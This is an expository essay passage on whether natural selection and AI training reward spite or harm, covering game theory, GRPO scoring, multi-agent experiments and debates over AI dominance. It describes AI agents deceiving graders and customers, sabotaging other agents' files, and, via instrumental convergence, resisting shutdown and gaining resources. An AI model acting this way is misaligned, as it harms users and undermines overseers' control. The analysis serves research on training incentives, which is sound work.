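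But when two spiteful players meet, each loses 3. If x is the share of spiteful players, a spiteful player averages 4 − 7x and a self-interested one averages 1.2(1 − x). These averages are equal when x is about 0.48. Everyone then averages 0.62, about half of what they would get if nobody were spiteful. Selection therefore spreads the preference through nearly half of this population, even though it lowers everyone's average payoff.

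### Why rivals must back down

In the two-firm market, spite can take over completely. Suppose one manager has s = 1/3, the other is self-interested, and each knows what the other is like. The spiteful manager wants to make more units than is most profitable, because this hurts the rival. The rival expects the extra output and makes fewer units. The spiteful manager ends up making 4.8 units and the rival 3.6, and the price is 3.6. The spiteful manager's firm earns 17.28, more than the 16 it would earn if both managers were self-interested, and the other firm earns 12.96.

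If both managers have s = 1/3, each makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5. That is less than the 16 each would earn if both were self-interested, but a self-interested manager who entered this population would do worse, earning 12.96. A manager with s = 1 would earn only 12, because competing so hard against rivals who also compete hard is wasteful. The population therefore stays at s = 1/3.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) explains that a preference affects a player's payoff both through the player's own actions and through the rival's response. When a player is already doing what is most profitable, a small change barely reduces the payoff. If one firm raises its output from 4 to 4.1 units and the rival stays at 4, the firm's profit falls from 16 to 15.99. If the rival responds by cutting its output to 3.95, the firm's profit rises to about 16.2, a gain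 about twenty times as large as the initial loss.

The response can also favour kindness. Suppose two people work on a joint project where each one's effort makes the other's more productive. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, covered both kinds of situation with one formula. If two players choose efforts a and b, the first player's payoff is

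a(m + kb − a)

where k is negative if each player's effort hurts the other and positive if it helps. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is k/(2 − k). In the market, m = 12 and k = −1, so the weight is −1/3, which is spite. With k = 0.5 it is +1/3, which is altruism.

The joint project with m = 12 and k = 0.5 shows why. Two self-interested partners earn 64 each. If one is instead spiteful, with s = 1/3, that partner works less in order to hurt the other, who then also works less, and the spiteful partner earns 62.9. If one instead has the stable degree of altruism, that partner works harder, the other then also works harder, and the altruist earns 64.3. Two such altruists earn 67.5 each.

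Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* if more from one player makes the other want to do less, and *strategic complements* if it makes the other want to do more. A reputation for aggression helps when aggression makes rivals hold back, as in chicken and the market for units. It often doesn't in price competition, because undercutting a rival tends to provoke a price cut in return. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested opponent defects whatever the other player is like, so a reputation for spite doesn't help.

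Possajennikov showed that once a population has reached the stable preference, it resists rare newcomers with other preferences. Heifetz and colleagues proved that, for any nonzero k between −0.4 and 0.5, populations also move to that preference from any starting mixture that includes every degree of spite and altruism. The predicted preference in these weaker interactions is moderate, with the population approaching s = 1/6 at k = −0.4.

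### When rivals can't see the preference

Spiteful players win no concessions when nobody can detect their preference. If the rival firm expects a self-interested competitor and makes 4 units, a manager with s = 1/3 makes 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 a self-interested manager would earn. In Chicken, a rare spiteful player whom nobody recognizes still faces an attack in 40% of contests and averages 1.2, the same as everyone else. Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that only selfish preferences are stable when players don't know each other's preferences.

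Hidden spite can still succeed under relative scoring. The manager who earned 15.56 left the rival with only 13.33, so if these are the only two firms and investors keep the more profitable one, the spiteful preference survives. In a large population it dies out, because most firms never meet this manager and earn 16.

In practice, players may recognize a rival's preference only some of the time. Heifetz and colleagues analysed this for overconfidence, which also makes people compete harder than is profitable. In one case of their model, with moderately strong rivalry, the population ends up overestimating the rewards of competing by 5.3% if rivals always recognize the bias. The overestimate falls to 2.6% if they recognize it in half of encounters and to 0.5% if they do so in one of ten, and it reaches zero only if they never recognize it.

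A preference for others' loss also has to be hard to fake. If self-interested players could bluff by claiming to enjoy a fight, rivals would learn to ignore the claim. Frank argued that some signs of emotion are difficult to fake or suppress. A person who could consciously control blushing might lie more successfully, but that control might also slow their automatic reactions to predators and enemies. Players who meet often enough can also infer each other's preferences from past behaviour.

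Macé and colleagues consider whether making an AI system less spiteful might get it worse deals from less scrupulous competitors. They expect this effect to be fairly small, since other systems may have little information about what shaped its preferences, or may have already settled their own policies. Such a lack of information would also weaken selection for spite as a commitment.

### Rivals who refuse to respond

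A threat also fails against someone who pays no attention to it. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added players to Possajennikov's model who choose one action and stick to it, whatever the other player's preferences. Earlier models had assumed that every player works out the best response to those preferences.

In a market where every firm always makes 4 units, a spiteful newcomer earns 15.56 while the others earn 16, so spite can't invade. But in a market where every manager has s = 1/3, a firm that always makes 4 units earns 13.33 while the others earn 13.5, so it can't invade either. Both populations can last, and which one appears may depend on the starting population.

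DiGiovanni and colleagues then accounted for the effort of thinking, since working out a response to each opponent presumably takes more time or energy than always doing the same thing. If working out a response lowers a player's payoff by even 0.01, a firm that always makes 4.5 units does slightly better among spiteful managers than they do. Once such firms are common, making fewer units is more profitable, and the only stable outcome is that everyone makes 4. Even a very small penalty for thinking therefore eliminates spite if players only ever face one kind of game.

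Real players face many kinds of games, and learning a separate action for each may take more effort than applying one preference to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten players who divided their time between two games, with a penalty for each separate action they used. When the penalty was large enough, general preferences returned. If one game involved strong mutual harm and the other weak mutual benefit, the population became spiteful even when only about a tenth of play was in the harmful game. If the two games were equally strong and common, it became mildly altruistic.

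These simulations show that spite can survive the costs of thinking, but not how likely that is. The team chose a cost for each separate action close to the lowest value that almost always produced general preferences. In most of the simulations, it was 200 times the cost of working out responses, which the team concedes may look unrealistic. The team argues that a player acquires a general method of reasoning once, while the costs of learning and recognizing separate situations keep adding up.

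Players who recognize their own kind are another threat to spite. A manager could produce 4.5 units against spiteful managers, earning the usual 13.5, but only 3 against another manager with the same policy. The price would then be 6 and both would earn 18. Game theorists call this a *secret handshake*, and some have concluded that it rules out any stable population that wastes resources on conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the handshake takes more computation than a fixed action or a simple preference, which could keep it from spreading. This reply fails if recognition takes little computation, as it might between identical programs.

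### Machines that make more machines

Selection can also hurt people without favouring any preference about them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms buy machines and supply them with electricity. Software in each machine divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines, which carry copies of that software. The efficient machine makes one replacement and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one new machine.

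The market can solve the problem if buyers can tell exactly what software a machine contains, because faulty machines then become worthless and firms have no reason to spend electricity on making extra ones. When buyers can't tell machines apart, a faulty machine gets as much electricity as any other. A faulty variety whose machines each make 1.1 copies per generation then grows about elevenfold in 25 generations, while the efficient machines only replace themselves.

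Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see an accurate but imperfect signal of what a machine has been producing. A smaller error gives a machine less of an advantage in copying, but it also makes the machine harder to distinguish, so the market's penalty shrinks even faster than the advantage. Some errors are therefore small enough to spread, however accurate the signal is. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume.

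This is closer to selfish harm than to spite, because the successful variety gains copies in a way that leaves people worse off. The machines don't attack people or compete with them directly. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) welcomed an earlier version as a formal model of claims that had lacked one, but questioned some of its assumptions. If each additional machine cost more to make, growth might stall. People might also find better contracts for controlling machines, and self-copying machines might displace other machines before they displaced human consumption.

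A machine that makes 1.001 copies of itself needs almost 700 generations to double its numbers relative to the efficient kind. Engineers who replaced the software sooner could remove the error before it became common, even if no buyer had noticed it. The result is therefore most worrying for systems that copy themselves quickly and that people rarely revise.

### Conditions for harm to spread

These conditions apply to genes, habits and software, as long as variants pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them.

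- Selection favours selfish harm when the actor ends up with more copies or more reward after paying for the harm. This can happen when rivals need the same scarce thing, when selection compares an actor with a few competitors, or when a variant can divert resources to its own copying without anyone stopping it.
- Selection favours true spite when the actor ends up with fewer copies, but its loss and the victims' loss make enough room for others that carry the same trait. The victims must be less likely to carry the trait than those who benefit.
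- Selection favours a spiteful preference when wanting others to lose leads to acts that improve a relative score. It can also do so without relative scoring if rivals recognize the preference, can't easily fake it themselves, and give way because of it.

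## What ordinary training by gradient descent rewards

Harm can raise a learner's score only if there is somebody to harm, the learner can affect them, and their loss counts in the learner's favour. Most of a language model's training doesn't meet even the first condition. The table shows which conditions hold in the usual stages of training, and in two variants in which developers score a model's answers against one another.

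| Stage | Is there anyone to harm? | Can the model affect them? | Does their loss raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | No | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning, each answer scored alone | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the scoring |
| Reinforcement learning, answers scored against one another | Yes, the other answers | No | It would |
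| The same, with all attempts in one environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Predicting text and copying examples

In pre-training, the error depends only on the probability the network gave to the word that came next. That word was already written, so the network can't change it. If a story says that a man struck his brother, raising the probability of "struck" from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the error by about 0.69. The same increase for "forgave" would lower it just as much if the story had used that word instead. Possible next words compete for probability, since their probabilities must add up to 1, but they can't act on each other. The network may pick up hostile habits by imitating the text, but making someone else worse off doesn't lower its error.

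Fine-tuning uses the same error on a smaller set of examples, so what it encourages depends on who chose them. Sometimes the model writes the examples itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1. The model wrote many candidate answers, and the developers kept the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training samples. Keeping only the top scorers can reward harming rivals, but here no answer could affect the others, so selection rewarded only good answers.

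R1 also went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, simple rules scored each answer for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. A model solving an equation under these rules has nobody to harm. The second stage added scores from a model that predicts which answers people prefer, so the reward also depended on people's likely reactions. This could reward harmful answers if people can be led to approve of them.

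### Answers that compete with one another

DeepSeek's training of R1 is an apparent exception. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the training program compares the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 16 answers per question for an early version of the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends starting with plain GRPO.

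Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. If four of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other four are wrong and get 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

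| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A right answer earns more credit when the other answers in its group are wrong, as in the relative scoring that can favour spite. Part of the resemblance is exact. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that without dividing by the standard deviation, comparing an answer's reward with the whole group's average is the same as comparing it with the average of the others and multiplying the difference by a constant. In Schaffer's terms, the comparison with the others gives each of the other seven rewards a weight of −1/7.

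But the model writes each answer without seeing the others, and the grader checks each one separately. No answer can lower another's reward, so an answer can gain only by being right. One set of parameters produces all eight answers and is updated in a single step that combines their results, so the answers are not individuals with separate descendants.

The comparison doesn't change the direction of that step on average. Adding the same amount to the score of every possible answer would push all of them up equally, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, the pushes cancel out. Subtracting the other answers' average therefore only removes noise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) states that for this to hold, the amount subtracted must not depend on the answer being scored.

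Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each improvement in accuracy counts, but it doesn't make the objective depend on rivals. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO comes close to maximizing arcsin(√p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. By this measure, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The model still does better only by answering correctly more often.

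Scoring formulas can nevertheless teach habits that nobody intended. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics questions using GRPO and found that its answers kept getting longer even when its rewards had almost stopped improving. Correcting the formula stopped this and made the wrong answers much shorter. Long-windedness harms no one, but it came from a detail of a formula that many developers had been using.

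Group scoring is now also used in pre-training. In *RLP* (2025), the network writes several short thoughts before predicting the next word, and each thought gets a reward based on how much it improves the prediction. If four thoughts get −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, all of them made the prediction worse, but the first still gets an advantage of +0.2 because it hurt the prediction least. Here too, a thought can't lower the others' rewards.

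### If the attempts share an environment

Suppose eight copies of a coding agent work at the same time in one folder, and one of them deletes a file that the others need. Deleting the file takes time, which lowers that copy's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but it lowers each of the others' chances by 30. The copy therefore gains 20 points relative to the average of the others, and training would encourage the deletion if the program scored each attempt against that average. If the program scored each attempt alone, the 10-point loss would lead training to discourage the deletion.

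In a group of eight, the total harm must be more than seven times the saboteur's own loss, so it has to be widespread. If the harm affects only one of the other seven, the average for all seven falls by about 4 points, less than the saboteur's loss of 10.

This can happen even when every attempt uses the same parameters. Training would make all eight agents more likely to delete files, even though all eight would then finish fewer tasks, because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, and an agent that deletes files does better than those that don't. The comparison is no longer harmless, because the amount subtracted now depends on what the agent does. However, training can only strengthen sabotage that the model sometimes tries, and developers can remove the incentive by giving each attempt its own copy of the folder.

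Attempts can also share conditions without being able to interfere with each other. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) compares two ways of running attempts when training agents with group scoring on tasks where tools sometimes fail and data may be out of date. In one, each attempt has its own luck with these problems. In the other, every attempt in a group has the same luck, but what an agent writes or breaks still affects only what that agent sees.

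*s³* (2026) trains agents that affect each other, but scores them so that they gain nothing by harming one another. Agents in a team share a message board, and eight teams attempt each problem separately. Every member of a team gets the same advantage, based on how the team did compared with the other seven. An agent that misled a teammate would lower its own score, and it can't interact with the other teams.

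### How far learning and natural selection are the same

Natural selection and gradient descent are closely related mathematically. George Price, Maynard Smith's co-author, also found an equation for how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is an individual's value of the trait and w is its fitness relative to the average. The first term, a covariance, is the change that occurs because individuals with some values leave more offspring than others. The second is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses this equation to write natural selection and most learning algorithms in a single form.

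Suppose half of a population is aggressive (θ = 1) and half is peaceful (θ = 0), and that aggressive animals leave an average of 1.1 offspring while peaceful ones leave 0.9. The covariance between fitness and the trait equals the trait's variance, 0.25, times the slope of fitness against the trait, 0.2. This gives 0.05, so the aggressive share rises from 50% to 55%. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope, but by a step size that an engineer chooses instead of by the variance. With a step size of 0.25 and a slope of 0.2, a parameter also moves by 0.05.

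The variation in an animal population determines the size of each evolutionary step, and if all the animals were alike, selection could not change the population. Gradient descent needs only one set of parameters. Frank shows that the population equation becomes the update rule for a single set of parameters as the variants cluster more closely around their average.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied the simplest kind of *neuroevolution*, which trains a network by random mutation. The program changes every parameter by a small random amount and keeps the mutant if the error falls. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU). With β = 10, for example, it keeps a mutant whose error is 0.1 higher 37% of the time.

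They proved that when the mutations are very small, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise added. The step size is βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations, and averaging over many runs removes the noise. If the program never keeps a mutant that does worse, the network still moves in the direction of gradient descent, but its step length no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. In simulations with shallow and deep networks, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size.

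The evolution in this proof involves one network at a time, and the mutant competes only with its parent. Whitelam and colleagues point out that no population is necessary, and that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Those are the schemes in which one network might gain by harming another.

Neither result shows that the two processes reward the same things. Frank calls his law "not an empirical hypothesis", since it is a way of writing down change, whatever causes it. The causes enter through the slope. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 10, a hawk's advantage over a dove is 2 − 5p, where p is the share of hawks, so the slope depends on what others do. In text prediction, the slope depends on the text and the network's own parameters, not on any rival.

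Some forms of machine learning do keep a population. Frank mentions methods in which several agents learn separately and the program occasionally replaces a weak one with a copy of a strong one. These methods bring back rivals and copying, but an agent could benefit from harming the others only if it had some way to affect them.

### The argument that machines lack a drive to dominate

Several writers have used the difference between training and evolution to argue that people needn't fear ambitious machines. The argument has four steps:

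1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and it doesn't supply the goals.
2. People seek dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
3. AI systems have not gone through that kind of selection.
4. So AI systems will not seek dominance, however intelligent they become, unless someone gives them that goal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people link the two because human intelligence came from an inherently competitive process, which bundled reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker also described the AI of 2019 as incapable of stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is no longer true of AI, but his argument about motives doesn't depend on it.

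The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case that year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Their best evidence for the second step comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, but males gain more by winning, so the Hawk-Dove game would predict that they fight more.

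Eric Drexler, who writes about the future of technology, gives the fullest defence of the third step in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). Evolution kept whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so every inherited capacity had to serve survival in some way. Training keeps parameters that reduce error on a task, and the system's own survival isn't part of the task. Wrong answers in GRPO also change the parameters just as right ones do, whereas a dead animal contributes nothing more to the next generation.

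Drexler's conclusion is narrower than the fourth step. He claims only that a drive to survive doesn't appear by default as the principle that organizes everything else. He notes that even a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, and that reinforcement learning, imitation of people or deliberate design could make them dangerous.

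The philosopher Maarten Boudry set out the optimists' case with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*. In *What Does AI Want?*, he takes the argument further and contends that a chatbot can't truly deceive anyone, because deception must serve the deceiver's interests and a chatbot has none. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about deception, but its genes become more common when the trick works. Once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools a user.

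That may be right about deployment, but it doesn't cover training. If a false answer fools the grader, the reward goes up and the training program makes similar answers more likely. This is the kind of feedback loop Boudry requires, except that it strengthens a tendency within one set of parameters instead of multiplying copies of a gene. A false statement can also cost someone money whether or not it serves any interest of the machine's.

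The four-step argument is strong against the idea that intelligence brings ambition with it. Its last step is weaker, because ruling out one cause of hostility doesn't rule out others.

### Harm without an evolved drive

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for causing harm even when it has no rivals. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each sale. It persuades 30% of customers if it describes the product honestly and 50% if it hides a defect, so it averages 3 points per customer when it is honest and 5 when it hides the defect. Training will favour deception, which is selfish harm. If a fifth of the deceived buyers complain, the developers would have to deduct more than 20 points per complaint to make honesty the better policy.

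Drexler himself worries about systems like this, citing social media algorithms, which companies tuned to hold people's attention and which, he argues, have produced addiction and polarization. That harm may be mostly a by-product, since a user's misery doesn't in itself raise the algorithm's score. The selling agent, by contrast, gains exactly what its customer loses, though neither system has to want anyone to suffer.

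Training may also produce motives that differ from what it rewarded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI, argue this in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to*. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

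Yudkowsky and Soares draw their evidence from people. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet few people are eager to donate sperm or eggs. In an online poll, they asked whether respondents would pay $1 for a million children to be born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes, which is the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. Nearly half of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll seriously, and it is weak evidence about gradient descent. But it illustrates how much a motive can differ from the result that selection favoured, as does the human habit of taking revenge on strangers in anonymous games.

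This makes a trained system's motives harder to predict, but gives no particular reason to expect spite. A model that has learned to hurt customers for points could perhaps become more willing to hurt people in general, but a model that has only solved equations has learned nothing of the kind.

The objection that worries most researchers is that an AI might harm people as a means to another goal, even if training neither rewarded harm nor distorted its motives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help with almost any final goal, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. A system whose only goal was to keep a website running could do so more reliably if it controlled more computers and nobody could switch it off, so it might deceive or disable people without any urge to dominate them. Quillette's *Why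 AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that commentators who imagine dominant AIs usually appeal to instrumental convergence and seldom to natural selection.

Pinker replies that such disasters require engineers foolish enough to give an untested machine control of everything, and a machine smart enough to seize the world but too stupid to understand what people meant. The first point relies, reasonably, on people being cautious. The second conflicts with his own premise that being smart is different from wanting something, since a machine could then understand what people meant and still not care.

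Drexler has a better answer. He accepts Bostrom's reasoning for systems that act on lasting goals of their own, but thinks developers can get the same benefits without building such systems. One model could propose plans, people could choose among them, and other models could carry out limited tasks with limited authority. As Drexler says, he has to show only that some designs avoid the danger. But the existence of such designs doesn't mean developers will choose them, and a company may find it cheaper to give the whole job to one agent.

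### Is spite as much an accident as kindness?

In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons to doubt that intelligent machines will turn out kind whatever their training. First, traits such as curiosity help people solve problems, but there are other ways to solve them. Second, kindness probably depended on details of human ancestry, such as life in tribes whose members couldn't easily deceive each other or tell exactly who was related to whom. Third, evolution and gradient descent work differently and unpredictably. Fourth, a machine that began with some kindness might lose it as it grew smarter and changed itself.

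The first three reasons apply almost as well to spite. Anger and revenge also solve a problem, because they deter people who would take advantage of others. A machine could solve that problem by calculation or might never face it. Anger and revenge probably also depended on living in small groups, where people kept meeting the same neighbours. So if gradient descent is unlikely to reproduce human compassion by chance, the same is true of human vindictiveness.

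The fourth reason is harder to apply to machines. A machine that examined its own motives might drop a grudge because it interfered with its other goals, but it might also drop kindness for that reason. If it wanted people to suffer as an end in itself, it would have no more reason to remove that desire than any other.

"Contingent" traits can also be common. Some wasps and some bacteria, which are only very distantly related, harm others in ways that also do great harm to themselves. Ants and naked mole-rats are distantly related too, and both help their kin to breed. In Possajennikov's model, the same equation produces spite when each player's effort hurts the other and altruism when it helps. Human feelings of malice and tenderness may be accidents of ancestry, but the pressures that favour harming or helping can recur wherever the incentives do. Ordinary training mostly lacks the incentives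 for spite, while developers deliberately reward friendly and helpful behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that this works in familiar situations, but they doubt that the motives behind the behaviour would still produce it in a much more capable system.

People would be less safe with a machine that had neither spite nor kindness than with one that had both. It could still harm people who were in its way, and without kindness it would have one less reason to stop.

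## Training AI agents against one another

For most of its training, a language model has no opponent whose loss could raise its score. Developers who train agents against one another add one on purpose, because a skilled opponent is hard to program by hand and an opponent that improves along with the agent keeps giving it something to learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, learned partly in this way.

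### Which methods use relative scoring

In *self-play*, an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. In *population training*, many agents learn at once, and copies of strong ones replace weak ones. In a *tournament*, agents compete and developers keep those that finish highest. Agents can also learn in a shared environment without anyone ranking them.

| Method | Whom the agent meets | Where relative scoring comes in |
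|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Only through the game, if one side's win is the other's loss |
| Population training | Other learners, or nobody | When the program decides which agents to copy |
| Tournament | Other contestants | Always, because only the top finishers stay |
| Shared environment, separate scores | Other learners | Nowhere |

Self-play is not competitive in itself. Two copies of an agent can play a game in which both can score well and neither gains merely because the other does badly.

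Developers can also choose how much a rival's success counts in an agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes teams of agents trained for a video game. A team received a reward of 2 for each point it scored and a penalty whenever the other team received a reward. A multiplier set the size of the penalty, so it worked like the weight s on a rival's payoff. Changing the multiplier greatly affected how the agents played.

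### Fighting over apples

Agents can learn to attack each other even when they aren't scored relative to each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind showed this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, with two agents gathering apples in a simple grid world. Each apple earned 1 point and grew back after a delay. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Each agent's reward depended only on its own apples, so hitting the other agent earned nothing.

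After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in worlds where apples were scarce. Suppose an agent can pick up to 10 apples in the time a removed rival stays away. If 10 apples grow in that time, sharing them would give each agent 5, so an agent gains 5 apples by removing its rival. If 30 grow, each agent can already pick 10, so removing the rival gains it nothing. Agents in the richest worlds indeed didn't learn to attack. A smaller prize also reduces fighting in the Hawk-Dove game.

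Agents also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. In the Hawk-Dove game, worse injuries make animals more cautious, because a dove can escape injury by running away. Holding back didn't protect an agent in this way, since its rival could still hit it. Two agents that both fired took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent that held back against an attacker had none. In most of the worlds that posed a dilemma, the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma, so both agents would have gathered more if neither had fired.

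In the apple-picking game, larger neural networks produced more aggressive agents. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They also built a hunting game in which two wolves earned more by catching prey together. Larger networks produced more cooperation there, because hunting together was the harder skill. Larger networks therefore helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more difficult, whether aggressive or cooperative.

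In *Artificial intelligence*, the technology writer Mike Loukides (2017) said the apple experiment showed nothing. He argued that an agent with a weapon and a reason to use it will naturally do so, and that people who don't want agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. He also pointed out that such an agent fires only when firing helps it win, never out of fear or for fun.

He is right that the shooting by itself is no surprise. The more useful finding is that agents attacked in poor worlds and shared in rich ones, though nobody had told them to. His remedy works for a video game, where the beam has few other uses. It is harder to apply to a coding agent, which must be able to delete files and could use that ability to sabotage another agent.

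### Agents that envy and agents that punish

The apple-gathering agents were rewarded only for their own apples. A year later, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) made agents' rewards depend on inequality as well. They reduced an agent's reward when others were doing better than it was, which they compared to envy, or when it was doing better than others, which they compared to guilt.

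One experiment tested envy in a game where five agents harvest apples, which grow back faster if other apples remain nearby. Once the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. An agent could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents without envy overharvested, but a single envious agent among the five made the harvest sustainable by fining whoever took too much. These fines fit the definition of punishment, since they changed what the others did later, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to them.

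Guilt worked better in a game where some agents had to clean a polluted river before any apples could grow. In groups of guilty agents, two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fining idle agents didn't make cleaning more attractive.

Another of their games comes close to testing for spite. Two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour hadn't yet collected, but it gained no apples itself. Ordinary agents didn't use the button, but envious agents did.

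A simplified version of the reward shows why. Suppose the poorer agent has 10 apples, its neighbour has 20, and each apple of difference subtracts 5 from the poorer agent's reward. Its total reward is 10 − 50 = −40. If it presses the button after the neighbour has collected 10, the total rises to 10. While the agent is behind, gaining an apple adds 6 to its reward, and the neighbour losing one adds 5, so it would give up one of its own apples to destroy two of the neighbour's. This spiteful preference disappears once the agent has caught up.

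But Hughes and colleagues had written the envy into the reward, so their result shows how an envious agent behaves but not whether competition could make an agent envious. They named that as a question for later research.

Agents can also learn to punish because punishing earns them reward. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents had trouble learning which berries had harmed them. They did better when eating poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished it, because the punishment was immediate.

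Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped the agents further during the middle stages of learning, probably because a pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. The game gave agents an incentive to punish offenders, according to a conference abstract by Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020). Their punishments are therefore evidence of learning from reward, but provide little evidence about whether they would punish without that incentive.

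### Language models trained to win

Researchers have since applied competitive training to language models. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. All three games were *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss, whereas in most real negotiations both sides can gain.

The same model played both sides of each game. After each game, the program compared each side's result with that side's average, since moving first can be an advantage. The opponent improved exactly as fast as the player, so the model kept winning about half its games. A model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, mostly by learning that opponent's weaknesses, and its general reasoning improved less.

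The training improved reasoning, as the team had intended. One model's average score on eight tests, mainly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had seen no such problems during this training. It also improved at games it hadn't practised. In one called Truth and Deception, its win rate against a Google model rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. The tests measured skill at reasoning and winning games, not whether the model had become more hostile or less willing to cooperate.

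Companies have a different reason to train models competitively, which is to win customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience would say about each message. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method.

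| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated audience's taste partly matched that of real people, who chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time when El and Zou showed them pairs of Llama's product descriptions.

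Most of the increases are small, however, and competition may not explain all of them. With the simpler version of the method, the share of Qwen's pitches with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches were hardly more popular than before, so whatever made them less accurate did not help Qwen win.

The victims in this experiment are customers and voters. One sales pitch can't damage another, so the model had no way to gain by harming its competitor. Some election messages did become more hostile to political opponents, but the simulated voters rewarded the message whether or not it hurt those opponents. This is selfish harm, like the salesman's lie about a defect. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only in the tasks the models had trained on, so nobody knows whether the sales model also became less honest in other tasks.

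### A test for wanting harm

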